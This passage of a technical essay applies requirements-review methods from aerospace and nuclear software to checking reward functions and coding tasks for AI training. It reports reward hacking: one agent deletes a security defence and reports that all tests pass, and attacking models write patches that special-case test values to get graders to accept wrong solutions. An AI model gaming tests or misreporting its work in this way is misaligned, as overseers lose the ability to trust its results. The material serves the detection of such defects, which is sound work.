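Three of the longer tables, which describe how the aircraft's software moves between modes, had 700 rows in total and still contained 57 overlaps. In one overlap, the software could go from one navigation mode to either of two others if the Doppler radar came on at a latitude between 70 and 80 degrees and a few other conditions held. The full table for that group of modes filled more than 14 pages. Many of the overlaps arose because the writers had carried ambiguities from older prose documents into the tables. A few of the 57 are probably harmless, since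 the combinations of events may be impossible.

The program didn't check these longer tables for missing cases, because by convention they can't have any. If a table doesn't mention an event, the mode stays as it was. This keeps the tables short, but an event the writer forgot looks the same as one that rightly changes nothing. A default reward of zero hides forgotten endings in the same way.

All of this took 245 seconds on a workstation of the time, not counting the time spent writing the tables. Reviewers of the shutdown software for the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada had done such checks by hand, on documents that weighed 40 kilograms. The computer scientist David Parnas observed that these simple checks distracted the reviewers from harder questions about safety.

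### Conflicts that can never occur

Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson built a similar tool for TCAS II, the system that warns airline pilots of a possible collision. Its requirements used a language called RSML, which combines diagrams of states with a table of conditions for each transition. The method has four steps:

1. For each state, collect the transitions that the same event can trigger.
2. Join the conditions of each pair with "and". If any combination of values satisfies both, report a conflict.
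3. Join the conditions of all the transitions with "or". If any combination satisfies none of them, report a gap.
4. Have an analyst examine each report.

Heitmeyer and colleagues report that the tool found errors that an extensive manual review had missed. The lecture slide *Deterministic transitions* shows one of these errors. In an early version of the requirements, identical conditions allowed the system to move from sensitivity level 4 to either level 2 or level 5. A second team later found the same conflict with a different technique.

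Many other reports were false. At first the tool treated each condition as a statement that could be true or false, without analyzing its meaning. For example, the conditions *x* − *y* > 1200 and *x* < 1200 + *y* cannot both be true. The tool represented them as two unrelated statements, *p* and *q*, which logic allows to be true together, so it reported a conflict. In the most complex parts of the requirements, there could be so many false reports that the real errors were hard to find. The developers added procedures that can reason about some kinds of arithmetic, and eventually concluded that a full theorem prover is often necessary.

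The A-7 checker was vulnerable to the same problem. For instance, it can show that the reactor's pressure modes don't overlap only if someone specifies that the upper pressure threshold is higher than the lower one. Someone has to write down every such fact as an environment assumption. A wrong assumption does more harm than a missing one, because it will suppress a true report.

### The same check on a reward

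The repaired delivery robot's three rules for how an episode ends give 10 points for a delivery, −50 for a collision and −15 for reaching step 200, so there are three pairs of rules to compare.

| Pair | Can both hold on one step? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery and time limit | Yes | The robot gets 10, −15 or −5, depending on the program |
| Collision and time limit | Yes | The robot gets −50, −15 or −65 |
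| Delivery and collision | Depends on the warehouse | The robot gets 10, −50 or −40 |

The hand calculation had already revealed the first overlap, but not the second. The second matters if the program checks the time limit first and stops there, because a collision on the last step would then be penalized no more than running out of time. The third overlap may be impossible. If the robot can scrape a shelf as it arrives, the specification needs a rule for that case. Otherwise, someone should record why it can't happen.

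Gaps are harder to find because the robot's reward has an "otherwise" rule, which gives −0.1 for any step that no other rule covers, so the reward always passes the covering test. To find gaps by machine, a team has to delete that rule and list the cases by name. For a coding task, these might be "submitted", "gave up", "ran out of time" and "sandbox failed". In some languages, such as Rust, the program then won't compile until each case has a value. This check would not catch the blocked aisle unless somebody had listed it.

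### Proving that a task contradicts its tests

Contradictions in coding tasks are often between the prose description and the tests. If the two conflict, no honest solution earns the reward. *SPECGUARD* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) shows an agent's patch for such a task. The description asked the agent to preserve a defence against session hijacking, but a corrupted test could not pass with the defence in place. The agent deleted the defence and reported that all tests passed.

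Their program, SpecGuard, looks for such conflicts before any agent runs. It tries to prove that no implementation *f* can satisfy both documents:

¬∃*f*. Spec(*f*) ∧ Test(*f*)

Here Spec is a formal version of the description and Test a formal version of the tests. Both are in Lean, a language whose small central program, the kernel, checks proofs mechanically. Three language-model agents do the translation:

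1. The first agent reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a working model of the intended behaviour.
2. The second translates each assertion in the tests, under instructions not to judge or repair it.
3. The third writes a connector, which feeds each test's input to the model and compares the output with what the test demands. If the model can't represent a test, the connector has to report that.
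4. Lean's kernel then checks that the model can represent every translated test and fails at least one.

One description specifies four-digit years, padded with zeros. The team had altered the test so that it expected "001" for the year 1. The first agent wrote a function that pads any number to four digits, the connector ran it on 1, and the result, "0001", didn't match the test. The proof consists of that comparison. SpecGuard's proofs generally involve no clever search, because Lean only has to run the model and check the result.

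To measure how often this works, Biyani and Dvijotham took 349 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench, a collection based on public Python projects, and changed each task's tests to contradict its description. They used the unaltered tasks as the sound ones.

| Model in all three roles | Conflicts caught | Caught with a proof | Wrongly cleared | Inconclusive | Sound tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
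| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |

Asking a model directly whether a task is contradictory does about as well on two of these measures. GPT-5.6 Sol, voting five times on each task, caught 60.2% of the contradictory tasks and flagged only 2.3% of the sound ones. But it never answered "inconclusive", so it labeled the other 39.8% of the contradictory tasks as sound.

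The proof may contribute less to catching conflicts than the separation between the agents does. In another version, the first agent wrote its model in ordinary Python and the program ran the tests against it. That version needed both the original and the altered tests, and it caught 74.8% of conflicts. SpecGuard caught 73.9% when it was also given both sets. Lean does provide a result that an outsider can recheck without trusting the model that produced it.

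### What to do with an inconclusive verdict

About a third of the contradictory tasks came back inconclusive with GPT-5.6 Sol. If a team withholds these along with the detected conflicts, it stops about 92% of the contradictory tasks, but also about 24% of the sound ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many tasks are contradictory to begin with. Suppose it is 100 in a pool of 1,000:

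| Policy | Contradictory tasks withheld | Sound tasks withheld | Contradictory share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's vote | 60 | 21 | 40 of 919, or 4.4% |
| SpecGuard, conflicts only | 57 | 54 | 43 of 889, or 4.8% |
| SpecGuard, conflicts and inconclusive | 92 | 216 | 8 of 692, or 1.2% |

The last policy looks attractive for training if tasks are plentiful. A team can also have a person read the 308 withheld tasks instead of all 1,000.

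Discarding the inconclusive tasks unread would probably change the mix of tasks by removing many of the hard algorithmic problems from the training set. Among the altered tasks, those that needed a substantial algorithm were inconclusive 69% of the time, compared with 28% for those that depended only on simple inputs.

Some inconclusive verdicts are correct. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerned something the description doesn't cover. For example, one description was about stacking matrices, but the altered test required a wrong entry in a matrix product. Better translation can't settle whether such a test contradicts the description, so the right response is to ask the task's author whether the test belongs there.

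The altered tests are also tidier than natural mistakes. Biyani and Dvijotham collected 22 real conflicts that developers reported on GitHub in 2026. SpecGuard caught nine (eight with a proof), cleared one, and returned "inconclusive" for the other twelve.

### Errors in the translation

A Lean proof is about the translated documents, so if the translation is wrong, the proof can be valid and still show nothing about the task. An expert in Lean audited 60 of SpecGuard's proofs and judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. All 60 came from tasks that were in fact contradictory, so the verdict was right even when the proof was spurious. In one case, the altered test required an error message where none was due. The model had no way to represent an error, so the connector was written to return "fails" without comparing anything. Lean accepted the proof because the translated statement was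 true.

Among 99 wrong verdicts that the team examined, 69% came from the connector, 20% from the model of the description, 8% from the translation of the tests and none from Lean. Translation is much easier for small, self-contained problems. On 187 competition-style tasks with specifications written by people, 180 of the generated specifications were provably equivalent to the human ones. It becomes harder in large projects, where two agents describe the same behaviour in different terms and a third has to match them up.

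SpecGuard also trusts the description completely. If somebody wrote the wrong thing there, the program will find fault with a correct test.

### Checks that are too strict or too loose

Tests can be far too lenient without contradicting the description. If they cover only half of what it asks for, a correct program satisfies both, so there is no conflict for SpecGuard to prove. Finding this gap requires checks that cover the whole description, and a language model is an obvious candidate to write them.

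*SPECGUARDBENCH* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to SpecGuard, measured how well coding agents do this. The researchers split the descriptions of 30 software features into 291 single requirements. For each requirement, a language model wrote a faulty version of the program that broke only that requirement and still passed the project's own tests. The agent saw the requirement, the code and a correct implementation, and had to write checks and inputs to run them on. Its checks counted as faithful if they rejected the faulty version and accepted every valid one, including versions that differed from the reference only in ways the requirement allowed.

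| Agent's model | Faulty version rejected | Valid version rejected | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |

These figures slightly overstate the agents' performance, because a check that is too strict still counts as faithful if none of the sample programs reveals the problem.

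In a subset of 100 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's checks rejected a valid program in 21, but rejected the reference solution in only four. Running the checks on the reference solution, which is the usual way to validate a new test, would therefore have missed most of the false alarms. In most of the other cases, the checks tested for something that the reference happened to do but that wasn't in the requirement. If used for grading, such checks would penalize correct solutions that differ from the reference.

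The team then showed the agents the faulty version as the reference on the same 100 tasks, without telling them it was faulty. The share of faithful checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 rejected the faulty version 33% of the time, down from 66%. When its checks failed on the reference, it usually treated the checks as wrong and changed them. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to treat the reference as wrong and still caught 78% of the faults, but its checks now rejected the correct program in 29% of tasks.

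This is a good reason to keep the reference solution away from whoever writes the checks, as SpecGuard keeps the tests away from its first agent. A person can then look into any disagreement between the solution and the checks. Zhong and colleagues didn't test agents that saw no reference, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Measuring what a specification leaves open

*SpecRL* awards points for completeness, which requires measuring how much a specification leaves open. It treats both the program and the specification as sets of input-output pairs. A specification is sound if it admits every pair the program can produce, and complete if it admits no others. A verifier checks only soundness, so a specification that requires nothing passes for every program.

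To measure completeness, the team runs the program on a few inputs, changes the outputs, and counts how many of the altered pairs the specification rejects. One example program returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. A weak specification requires only that the result for a non-empty list be at least as large as every element. A stronger one also requires that result to be in the list.

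| Input | True output | Altered output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| empty list | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |

The weak specification scores 1/4 and the stronger one 3/4. To score 4/4, the specification needs a rule for the empty list.

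Specifications in published collections can score badly on this test. One, for a program that searches a list for a name, requires any reported match to exist but requires nothing when the program reports no match. It therefore accepts a program that always answers "not found", and it rejected only two of eight altered results.

Building more than 58,000 altered pairs for about 5,000 programs cost only about $250 in model fees. But a finite set of pairs can miss gaps, so a perfect score doesn't prove completeness. The score also compares the specification with the program rather than with the designer's intent, so if the program has a bug, a specification that describes the bug exactly scores highest.

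The same method should work for a reward, with a good episode in place of the program's true output. The reviewer takes the record of a successful delivery, changes one entry for the worse, and recalculates the return. For the warehouse robot, four such changes might be a touch on the contact sensor, a platform weight that drops to zero halfway through, a person ten centimetres away, and a battery that is almost flat on arrival. Only the touch lowers the return, so the reward scores 1/4. A low score doesn't prove there is a fault, since the designer may have left out the battery on purpose, but each altered record that keeps its full return needs an entry on the form. If the robot had no weight sensor, the record would contain no weight to change, and this check would miss the lost parcel.

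## How many defects requirements reviews catch in conventional software

A program can find a missing case only among things that somebody has already written down. People have to find the rest by reading, and even careful readers miss many. Two teams reviewed the A-7's requirements and overlooked 17 missing cases that a program then found. Conventional software has a much longer record of such reviews than AI training does, but most of it covers errors that reviewers missed, and only a few studies counted the ones they caught.

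### Errors that got past the reviewers

Engineers testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft logged 387 software errors. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, judged 87 of the Voyager errors and 122 of the Galileo errors to be safety-related, because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. Lutz traced each of these errors from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, such as misunderstanding an interface specification, and then to whatever made that mistake likely, such as poor communication between systems engineers and programmers.

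The faults fell into four types. The last column of the table adds a counterpart from the delivery robot's reward.

| Type of fault | What was wrong | Counterpart in the robot's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The function existed but did not do what was required | A progress bonus that pays for driving back and forth |
| Operating | A necessary operation was missing, often a check that an input was reasonable | No rule for a failed contact sensor |
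| Conditional | A condition or limit had the wrong value | A collision penalty of 5 where the task needs 50 |
| Interface | The software interacted incorrectly with another component | A learning algorithm that clips both penalties to −1 |

Behavioural faults, in which the software had a rule but the rule was wrong, made up about half of the safety-related errors (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo). Conditional faults were the type most likely to be safety-related, at 73%. Reviewers can use a completeness check to ask whether somebody chose a limit deliberately, but the check will not catch a deliberately chosen limit that is wrong.

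Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams. The other three types came mainly from failures to recognise or understand a requirement, and nearly half of the safety-related errors of that kind involved a missing requirement. Errors that weren't safety-related more often began in the design phase. Lutz's results support looking for missing requirements early, especially where safety is at stake. In many other errors, though, the requirement existed and somebody misread it.

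Software in service has failed for similar reasons. Prokop, in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, classified 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, most of them in aerospace, in which automation behaved unexpectedly and caused a loss or a close call. In 40% of the incidents, the error came from absent code, which includes missing requirements and unanticipated situations (NASA bulletin, 2023).

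Two NASA teams worked on the collection over two years. They counted code as absent if adding some could have averted the problem. This test is generous because whoever applies it already knows what went wrong, so they also asked whether anyone could reasonably have known in advance. The answer was no for 16% of the incidents, most of which also count as absent code. Even if all of them did, that would leave about 13 of the 55 incidents where code was missing and a reasonable effort could have revealed the need for it.

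Prokop doubts that better requirements alone would have prevented many of the failures. On the F-22 fighter's first deployment in 2007, its software malfunctioned at the international date line. Somebody could have written a requirement that calculations must allow for crossing the line, but only if they had thought of the date line first. Prokop suggests that a test under realistic flying conditions might have been a better way to find the problem.

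In 85% of the incidents, the software kept running but produced wrong output. Similarly, a faulty reward function keeps returning values without crashing the training run.

These studies describe the errors that remained after other checks, so their test logs and accident reports leave out defects that a review had already found and corrected. If missing requirements account for 40% of failures, reviewers may be bad at noticing what is missing, or specifications may omit so many requirements that even a good review misses many of them. Calculating a detection rate requires counting both the defects reviewers found and the ones they missed.

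### Why a matching question is not a caught error

Lutz next took safety-related errors of this kind, found in spacecraft testing, and counted how often the checklist addressed their causes. *Safety Analysis of Requirements for a Product Family*, by Lutz, Helmer and colleagues, cites the result, which Lutz published in 1996.

It is much easier for a checklist to cover an error than for a reviewer to catch it, as one of Prokop's incidents shows. The solar observatory SOHO went into a spin and lost communication after its software used data from a gyroscope that had no power. The last question on Lutz's list fits this case well, since it asks which inputs, if lost, could lead to a hazardous state. Anyone who knows about the gyroscope can see the match quickly, but a reviewer before launch would have had to ask the question about every input on the spacecraft, with no hint as to which one mattered.

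To catch the error, the reviewer would have had to ask the question about that gyroscope, imagine it switched off while the software still read it, and see that the specified response was wrong. The project would then have had to accept the finding and change the document. People can fail at any of these steps, for instance by marking a default value as "chosen" without thinking about it.

The share of past errors that a checklist addresses is best read as an upper limit on the share it would have caught. It also doesn't measure false alarms. A list of vague questions could address every past error and still be useless, because each question would also apply to hundreds of harmless details.

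Atherton judged the jet engine incidents in the same retrospective way, and concluded that more thorough completeness checks could have caught a pattern of common problems. One factor in the fireball incident was that the pilots operated the engine in a way its designers had not foreseen and so had not tested. The manufacturers reproduced the event easily once they knew the conditions, but it is much harder to say whether a reviewer with a checklist would have thought of them beforehand.

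Leveson reports more direct support from experiments on spacecraft systems at NASA and the Japanese space agency. The people who developed the criteria judged them useful for detecting important information that specifications commonly omit, but Leveson gives no detection rate.

### Thirty-four issues in an aircraft display

In 1998 Lutz and colleagues published the results of using the checklist on a live project. Rockwell was developing a family of cockpit displays that show pilots information such as the aircraft's orientation and the autopilot's status. The requirements for the new displays were still being developed, so the reviewers worked mainly from the specifications of three existing ones. The software was in the highest criticality category because an undetected error could contribute to a catastrophic failure.

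The team merged several versions of the checklist into one with 46 items and sorted the items by the part of the requirements each one examines. They used a model with four relations between the software and the world.

| Relation | What it describes | Checklist items | Items the notation already satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| IN | How quantities in the world become inputs to the software | 12 | 8 |
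| OUT | How the software's outputs affect the world | 5 | 2 |
| REQ | What the system as a whole must do | 34 | 5 |
| NAT | What the environment makes possible or impossible | none directly | – |

(The items add up to more than 46 because some apply to more than one relation.)

The reviewers chose 28 items that seemed relevant at that stage and applied them to a component with eight states. For a second component, which had 74 states, they used only five. They drew diagrams of the software, worked through the items and sent a list of issues to the project. Leaving aside typing errors and small inconsistencies, they raised 34:

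| What happened to the issue | Number |
|---|---|
| The project updated its documents | 11 |
| The question stayed open for the developers to decide | 9 |
| Other requirements or design details answered it | 8 |
| The reviewer had misunderstood something | 6 |

Eleven confirmed gaps are a good result for a partial review, especially since the three reviewers knew nothing about flight displays when they started. One open issue was that an icon disappears when an error flag comes on, but nothing required it to reappear when the flag cleared. The equivalent for the delivery robot is having no rule for what happens after a blocked aisle clears. Most of the gaps were easy to fix at this stage, and the team thought some would have been difficult to fix once a design existed.

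Between 32% and 59% of the issues were worth raising, depending on how many of the open questions were real gaps. A reviewer of a reward should expect something similar. Many of the questions on a first form will have an answer in another file, and some will come from a misreading. The Rockwell team kept the effort of handling these low by passing each list quickly to engineers who knew the displays. For later issues, they paired a question such as "What if data arrives faster than the software can handle it?" with a proposed answer such as "Excess data is ignored", so the engineer only had to confirm or correct the answer.

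The study can't show how many gaps the reviewers missed, because nobody had an independent list of them. It also can't separate the effect of the checklist from that of the modelling, because Lutz and colleagues found issues both by drawing the diagrams and by applying the checklist. Anyone who draws a careful diagram of a specification is likely to notice gaps without a checklist. Lutz had also written the plain-English version of the criteria, and the company whose displays the team reviewed helped to pay for the research. However, the project's engineers decided which issues led to changes, so the count of 11 doesn't depend on the reviewers' opinion of their own work.

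Some items couldn't be answered at the requirements stage. For example, whether any path leads to a hazardous state can depend on design details that don't exist yet. Lutz and colleagues required the developers to answer such items later, and recorded why each one was still open. The equivalent on a reward form is an entry marked "open" with a note on what would resolve it, such as "depends on whether the grader keeps files between attempts".

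Other answers depended on the customer. If the hardware detected no activity in a certain data buffer, one airline's display might show an error while another's showed nothing. Both behaviors are legitimate, so the reviewers could only ask the project team to record its choice.

The empty row in the first table is the most serious limitation. No item examined what the environment makes possible, and many requirements go wrong there. *AutoReq* (2017) cites an aerospace project in which incorrect facts about the world outside the software accounted for 49% of requirements errors. One project can't establish a general rate, but it is a good reason to spend time on the last row of the reward questions, which covers what must be true of the world for a high return to mean the job is done.

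The last column of that table shows that the project satisfied 15 of the 46 items by writing the requirements in a suitable notation, so reviewers didn't have to check them. Ten of the 15 concern the connections between software and hardware, where a notation can force the writer to fill in a field. The notation satisfied only five of the 34 items about required behaviour. Leveson found that engineers considered the criteria very useful but hard to apply as a checklist, so she built as many as possible into her specification language. She also cautions that nobody had shown by experiment that formal notation by itself leads people to find omissions.

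### Starting from the accident instead

Lutz and colleagues also examined the displays with two kinds of hazard analysis. These methods start from something going wrong rather than from the specification, as a checklist does.

For the forward search, called failure modes and effects analysis, the team took one input or event at a time, supposed it was absent, wrong, late or out of order, and worked out what the pilot would see. They found nine possible hazardous situations. The three that worried them most were a display that shows the autopilot as off when it is on, a false fault warning, and a guidance symbol that stays on the screen when it should disappear.

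The team built fault trees for the backward search. A fault tree has the unwanted event at the top, and each level below lists the combinations of causes that could produce the level above. For example, the tree for "symbol displayed when it should be removed" has branches for an undetected pitch failure, an undetected roll failure, an unnoticed unusual attitude and an undetected failure of the flight control system. Below these, the causes were soon in the systems that supply the display's data, which the team had no mandate to examine. They found this search less effective than the forward one.

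Together the two searches suggested requirements of a kind the checklist had not produced, such as that the software should ignore momentary faults and check whether the elements on the screen are consistent with each other. A completeness item can reveal that an input has no rule for bad values, but a scenario is needed to reveal that two correct rules can show a pilot contradictory symbols.

In the forward search for a reward, the reviewer supposes that each signal is missing, stale or wrong and recalculates the return. In the backward search, the reviewer starts from an unwanted episode, such as one that earns full reward despite a crushed parcel, and works out what would have to happen for it to be rewarded. The backward search will run into the same difficulty at the edge of the system, because the reviewer needs permission and knowledge to follow causes into the grader's servers or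 a website that the task depends on.

Analysts use fault trees and failure mode tables to look for things that break. STPA, Leveson's method, which Senczyszyn and colleagues adapted to reinforcement learning, rests on a different theory of accidents. Atherton explains that this theory takes constraints rather than failures as its basic element, so an analyst looks for safety constraints that the system doesn't enforce. An accident can therefore happen even when every component works. Prokop's collection fits this view, since the software in all 55 incidents arguably did exactly what its programmers had written. Reward hacking fits it too, because nothing has broken and the system is receiving exactly the reward that the formula specifies. This argument concerns what each method can look for, and doesn't establish how many hazards STPA finds that fault trees miss.

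### Reviews under controlled conditions

To measure a detection rate, researchers need a document whose faults they already know. Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili used such a document in an experiment published in 1995, with 48 graduate students as reviewers. In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at the telecommunications company Lucent.

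Teams of three reviewed two specifications, one for a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator and one for a car's cruise control. The documents were 24 and 31 pages long, largely in the same tabular notation as the A-7's requirements. The researchers searched the documents themselves and found 42 faults in the first and 26 in the second. They had planted none of these, which were either in the originals or introduced by accident when the researchers reformatted the documents. Each reviewer had two hours to read a document, and then the team met to compile a single list of faults.

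Teams used one of three methods:

- In ad hoc reading, each reviewer had a list of fault types, such as missing functions and inconsistent information, and no further help.
- In checklist reading, every reviewer on the team had the same detailed questions, which the researchers had collected from industrial checklists.
- In scenario reading, each reviewer had a different set of step-by-step procedures for finding one class of fault. One looked for inconsistent data types, one for incorrect functions, and one for missing or ambiguous functions.

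The table gives the average share of the known faults that a team reported.

| Reviewers and document | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Scenarios gave the best average in every row. Students found 51% of defects with scenarios, compared with 35% for the other two methods pooled, and professionals found 38%, compared with 21%. Among the professionals, the worst inspection with scenarios found more defects (27%) than the best one with a checklist (19%).

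The checklist did no better than ad hoc reading for the students and significantly worse for the professionals. One question that Porter and Votta quote, about what happens if input arrives faster than the software can process it, is almost the same as a question on Lutz's list. They argue that such questions are too general and come with no strategy for answering them. Working through the list may also have used up time that the ad hoc teams spent reading, though the experiment didn't test this. The checklist was not Leveson's, so its detection rate doesn't apply directly to her criteria, but her engineers' complaint about the checklist format is consistent with this result.

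Even with the best method, a professional team missed about three-fifths of the known faults. Across the whole experiment, teams' detection rates ranged from 12%, or three of 26 faults, to 74%, achieved by a student team using scenarios. These are shares of the faults the researchers had found, so the true rates are lower if any faults escaped both the teams and the researchers.

Real reviews may catch more or fewer faults than these did. The participants had little time, didn't know the systems and couldn't question the people who wrote the documents, which would lower their scores. But industrial specifications are much longer, and most are in ordinary prose, which may make faults harder to find. The professionals found fewer faults than the students in every comparison. The students were taking a course in formal methods, which may have made the tabular notation easier for them, so the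 gap probably isn't good evidence about professional skill in general.

Only six teams of professionals took part, so there were four inspections for each method. Teams that used scenarios for their first document kept using them for the second, because they couldn't forget what they had learned. Some teams therefore used only scenarios, and the researchers couldn't rule out that these teams happened to be better reviewers. The results from 16 student teams make it less likely that this fully explains the difference between methods.

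*A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) reports an independent run of the same comparison, using the original team's materials, with partly different results. It also describes difficulties in applying those materials to reviewers with different skills and a different working culture. The advantage of scenarios is therefore less certain than it appeared from the original group's two experiments. Porter and Votta expected that each organisation would have to develop its own scenarios.

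### Turning questions into procedures

Porter and Votta estimated that the scenarios covered about half of the faults that the checklist covered. The best student team must have found many faults that its assigned procedures didn't cover, since those procedures covered less than half of all the faults. Searching carefully for one kind of fault probably makes a reviewer read the rest of the document more closely too.

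The questions about rewards can become procedures in the same way. Jaffe and colleagues ask whether the response to out-of-range values is specified for every input. A reviewer can answer yes after a quick look. Following a procedure, the reviewer would list every signal, write down one impossible value for each, and calculate the resulting reward.

To check the delivery robot's time limit, one reviewer might list every way an episode can end, calculate the remaining return for each with 1, 50 and 120 steps left, and mark any pair of endings that the warehouse manager would rank in the opposite order. This would have exposed the robot's incentive to wait in silence after finding a blocked aisle late in an episode. A second reviewer could recalculate the return for altered records of a successful delivery, and a third could list the assumptions about the warehouse. Each reviewer would have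 only part of the question list and would produce a result for every step.

Most organisations hold a meeting to combine the reviewers' findings, but in this experiment the meetings lost slightly more faults than they added. The professional teams found another 5.0% of the faults at the meeting, on average, but dropped 6.7% that one of their members had already found. For students the figures were 3.9% and 7.2%. The net loss for the professionals was well within the range of chance. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues talked reviewers out of a finding, or that reviewers forgot what they had seen or couldn't reconstruct it. Losses may be larger in industry, where the meeting often comes a week or two after the reading, compared with a day or two in the experiment. A team can avoid these losses by keeping every reviewer's written form and requiring a written reason before anyone deletes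 an entry.

### Branches missing from the diagram

All three methods in the experiment gave the reviewers a description of what to look for. Such a description can lead reviewers to miss faults that it omits. When the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people fault trees with important branches missing, they failed to consider the missing causes. According to Leveson, he attributed this to "out of sight, out of mind". She bases her warning that an incomplete description can be worse than none partly on his experiment.

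The experiment used fault trees rather than requirements reviews, so it doesn't show how many gaps a reviewer will miss for this reason. But a completed reward form closely resembles a pruned fault tree, because every row has an answer and nothing indicates that a row is missing. A reviewer who receives the form first will tend to check the existing rows rather than look for missing ones.

One precaution is to give the second reviewer only a description of the job, and ask them to list the outcomes that matter and the ways the task could end before they see the form. Comparing their list with the form then shows what is missing from either. SpecGuard hides the tests from its first agent for much the same reason. In the warehouse, someone who has never seen the reward might well write down "parcel falls off", which nothing in the designer's list of signals suggests.

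### Estimating what a review has missed

One way to catch more faults is to use two teams. If each professional team using scenarios finds 38% of the faults, and the two teams' chances of finding any given fault are independent, together they should find 1 − 0.62 × 0.62, or about 62%.

They will probably find less, because some faults are hard for everybody. Prokop cites an experiment by Brilliant and colleagues in which programs based on the same specification failed on the same cases substantially more often than independent programs would have. Prokop concludes that, to get real diversity, a project should start from different requirements and keep the work separate through testing. For a review, this means giving the second team a different starting point as well as different people.

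A language model can cheaply provide a second reading, but its usefulness depends on whether it finds different problems from the first reader. Zhong and colleagues gave the coding agents they tested each requirement, whereas a completeness reviewer has to find requirements that nobody stated, so their results don't show how well a model would do that.

Two separate reviews also allow a rough estimate of what remains, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one reviewer finds 10 gaps in a reward and its task, another finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 4 of the first one's 10, or 40%. If that is also the reviewer's rate for gaps in general, the 8 gaps are 40% of the total, and the total is 20:

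*N* = (10 × 8) / 4 = 20

Together the reviewers have found 10 + 8 − 4 = 14 different gaps, so about 6 of the estimated 20 remain. If only one gap had been on both lists, the estimate would be 80 gaps, with 63 still to find, and it would make sense to rewrite the specification before reviewing it again.

With numbers this small, the estimate is very rough, and it tends to be too low. When both reviewers find the obvious gaps and miss the subtle ones, their lists overlap heavily and the formula gives a low total. A gap that neither could have found doesn't affect the estimate. If neither reviewer knows that parcels sometimes fall off the platform, their lists could match perfectly and the formula would estimate that no gaps remain.

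## What audits of AI training tasks caught and missed

Several developers of language models now check their tasks before training by having a model search for wrong solutions that the grader accepts. They then repair the defects it finds. One advantage over reading a requirements document is that a reviewer who suspects a grader is too lenient can run a wrong solution and see what reward it gets. But the search finds only the wrong solutions that somebody thinks of trying.

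### Checks before training

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Xiaomi on two large models, describes how Xiaomi checks coding tasks that have a reference solution. It runs the tests before and after applying the solution. Tests of new behaviour must fail the first time and pass the second, while tests of existing behaviour must pass both times. The results must also stay the same over eight repeat runs.

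A coding agent then attempts each task four times. A second model reviews the attempts with the task description, the tests and the reference solution. It writes down what a correct solution must do, judges each attempt, then compares its judgement with the reward. If it marks a rewarded attempt wrong, the tests may be too lenient. If it marks an unrewarded attempt correct, the tests may be too strict, or the run may have failed.

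The developer IQuest Research describes similar checks in *IQuest-Q1* (2026). The reference solution must pass and an empty one must fail. A model also checks for leaked solutions and for inconsistencies between the instructions and the grader. During training, IQuest's design excludes failures caused by the environment and discards any attempt where the grader was at fault.

These routines answer some of the completeness questions by experiment, such as whether repeated test runs agree and whether the tests pass before the model changes anything. Neither company reports how many defects each check caught.

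### Forty-nine tasks under attack

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, took the first 50 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and dropped one whose reference solution didn't pass. SWE-bench Verified is a version of SWE-bench from which human annotators had removed tasks with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. An attacking model saw the problem description, the tests a solution had to pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference solution. It wrote up to three patches per task that were meant to pass the tests without solving the problem.

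A patch that passes the tests may be correct, so Rajan compared each passing patch with the reference solution, first as text and then by running both on the same inputs. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the reference on at least one input. Claude Sonnet 4, as the attacker, got patches past the tests on 14 of the 49 tasks. On three of those, every passing patch was the reference solution, which left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%. The first version of the paper lacked this comparison and reported 28.6%.

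Many of the wrong patches special-cased values from the tests, such as a particular file name or database name. Others handled only the one example in the tests. A legitimate alternative solution can also produce a different result, so Rajan gives a second, stricter count that includes only differences on a case that the problem description mentions. By that count, four tasks were hackable.

### Why the rate depends on the attacker

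Rajan then repeated the attack on the same tasks with a stronger model, with and without the excerpt from the reference solution.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Hackable | Hackable by the stricter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 32 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the excerpt (average of three runs) | 24 | 32.0% | 10.2% |

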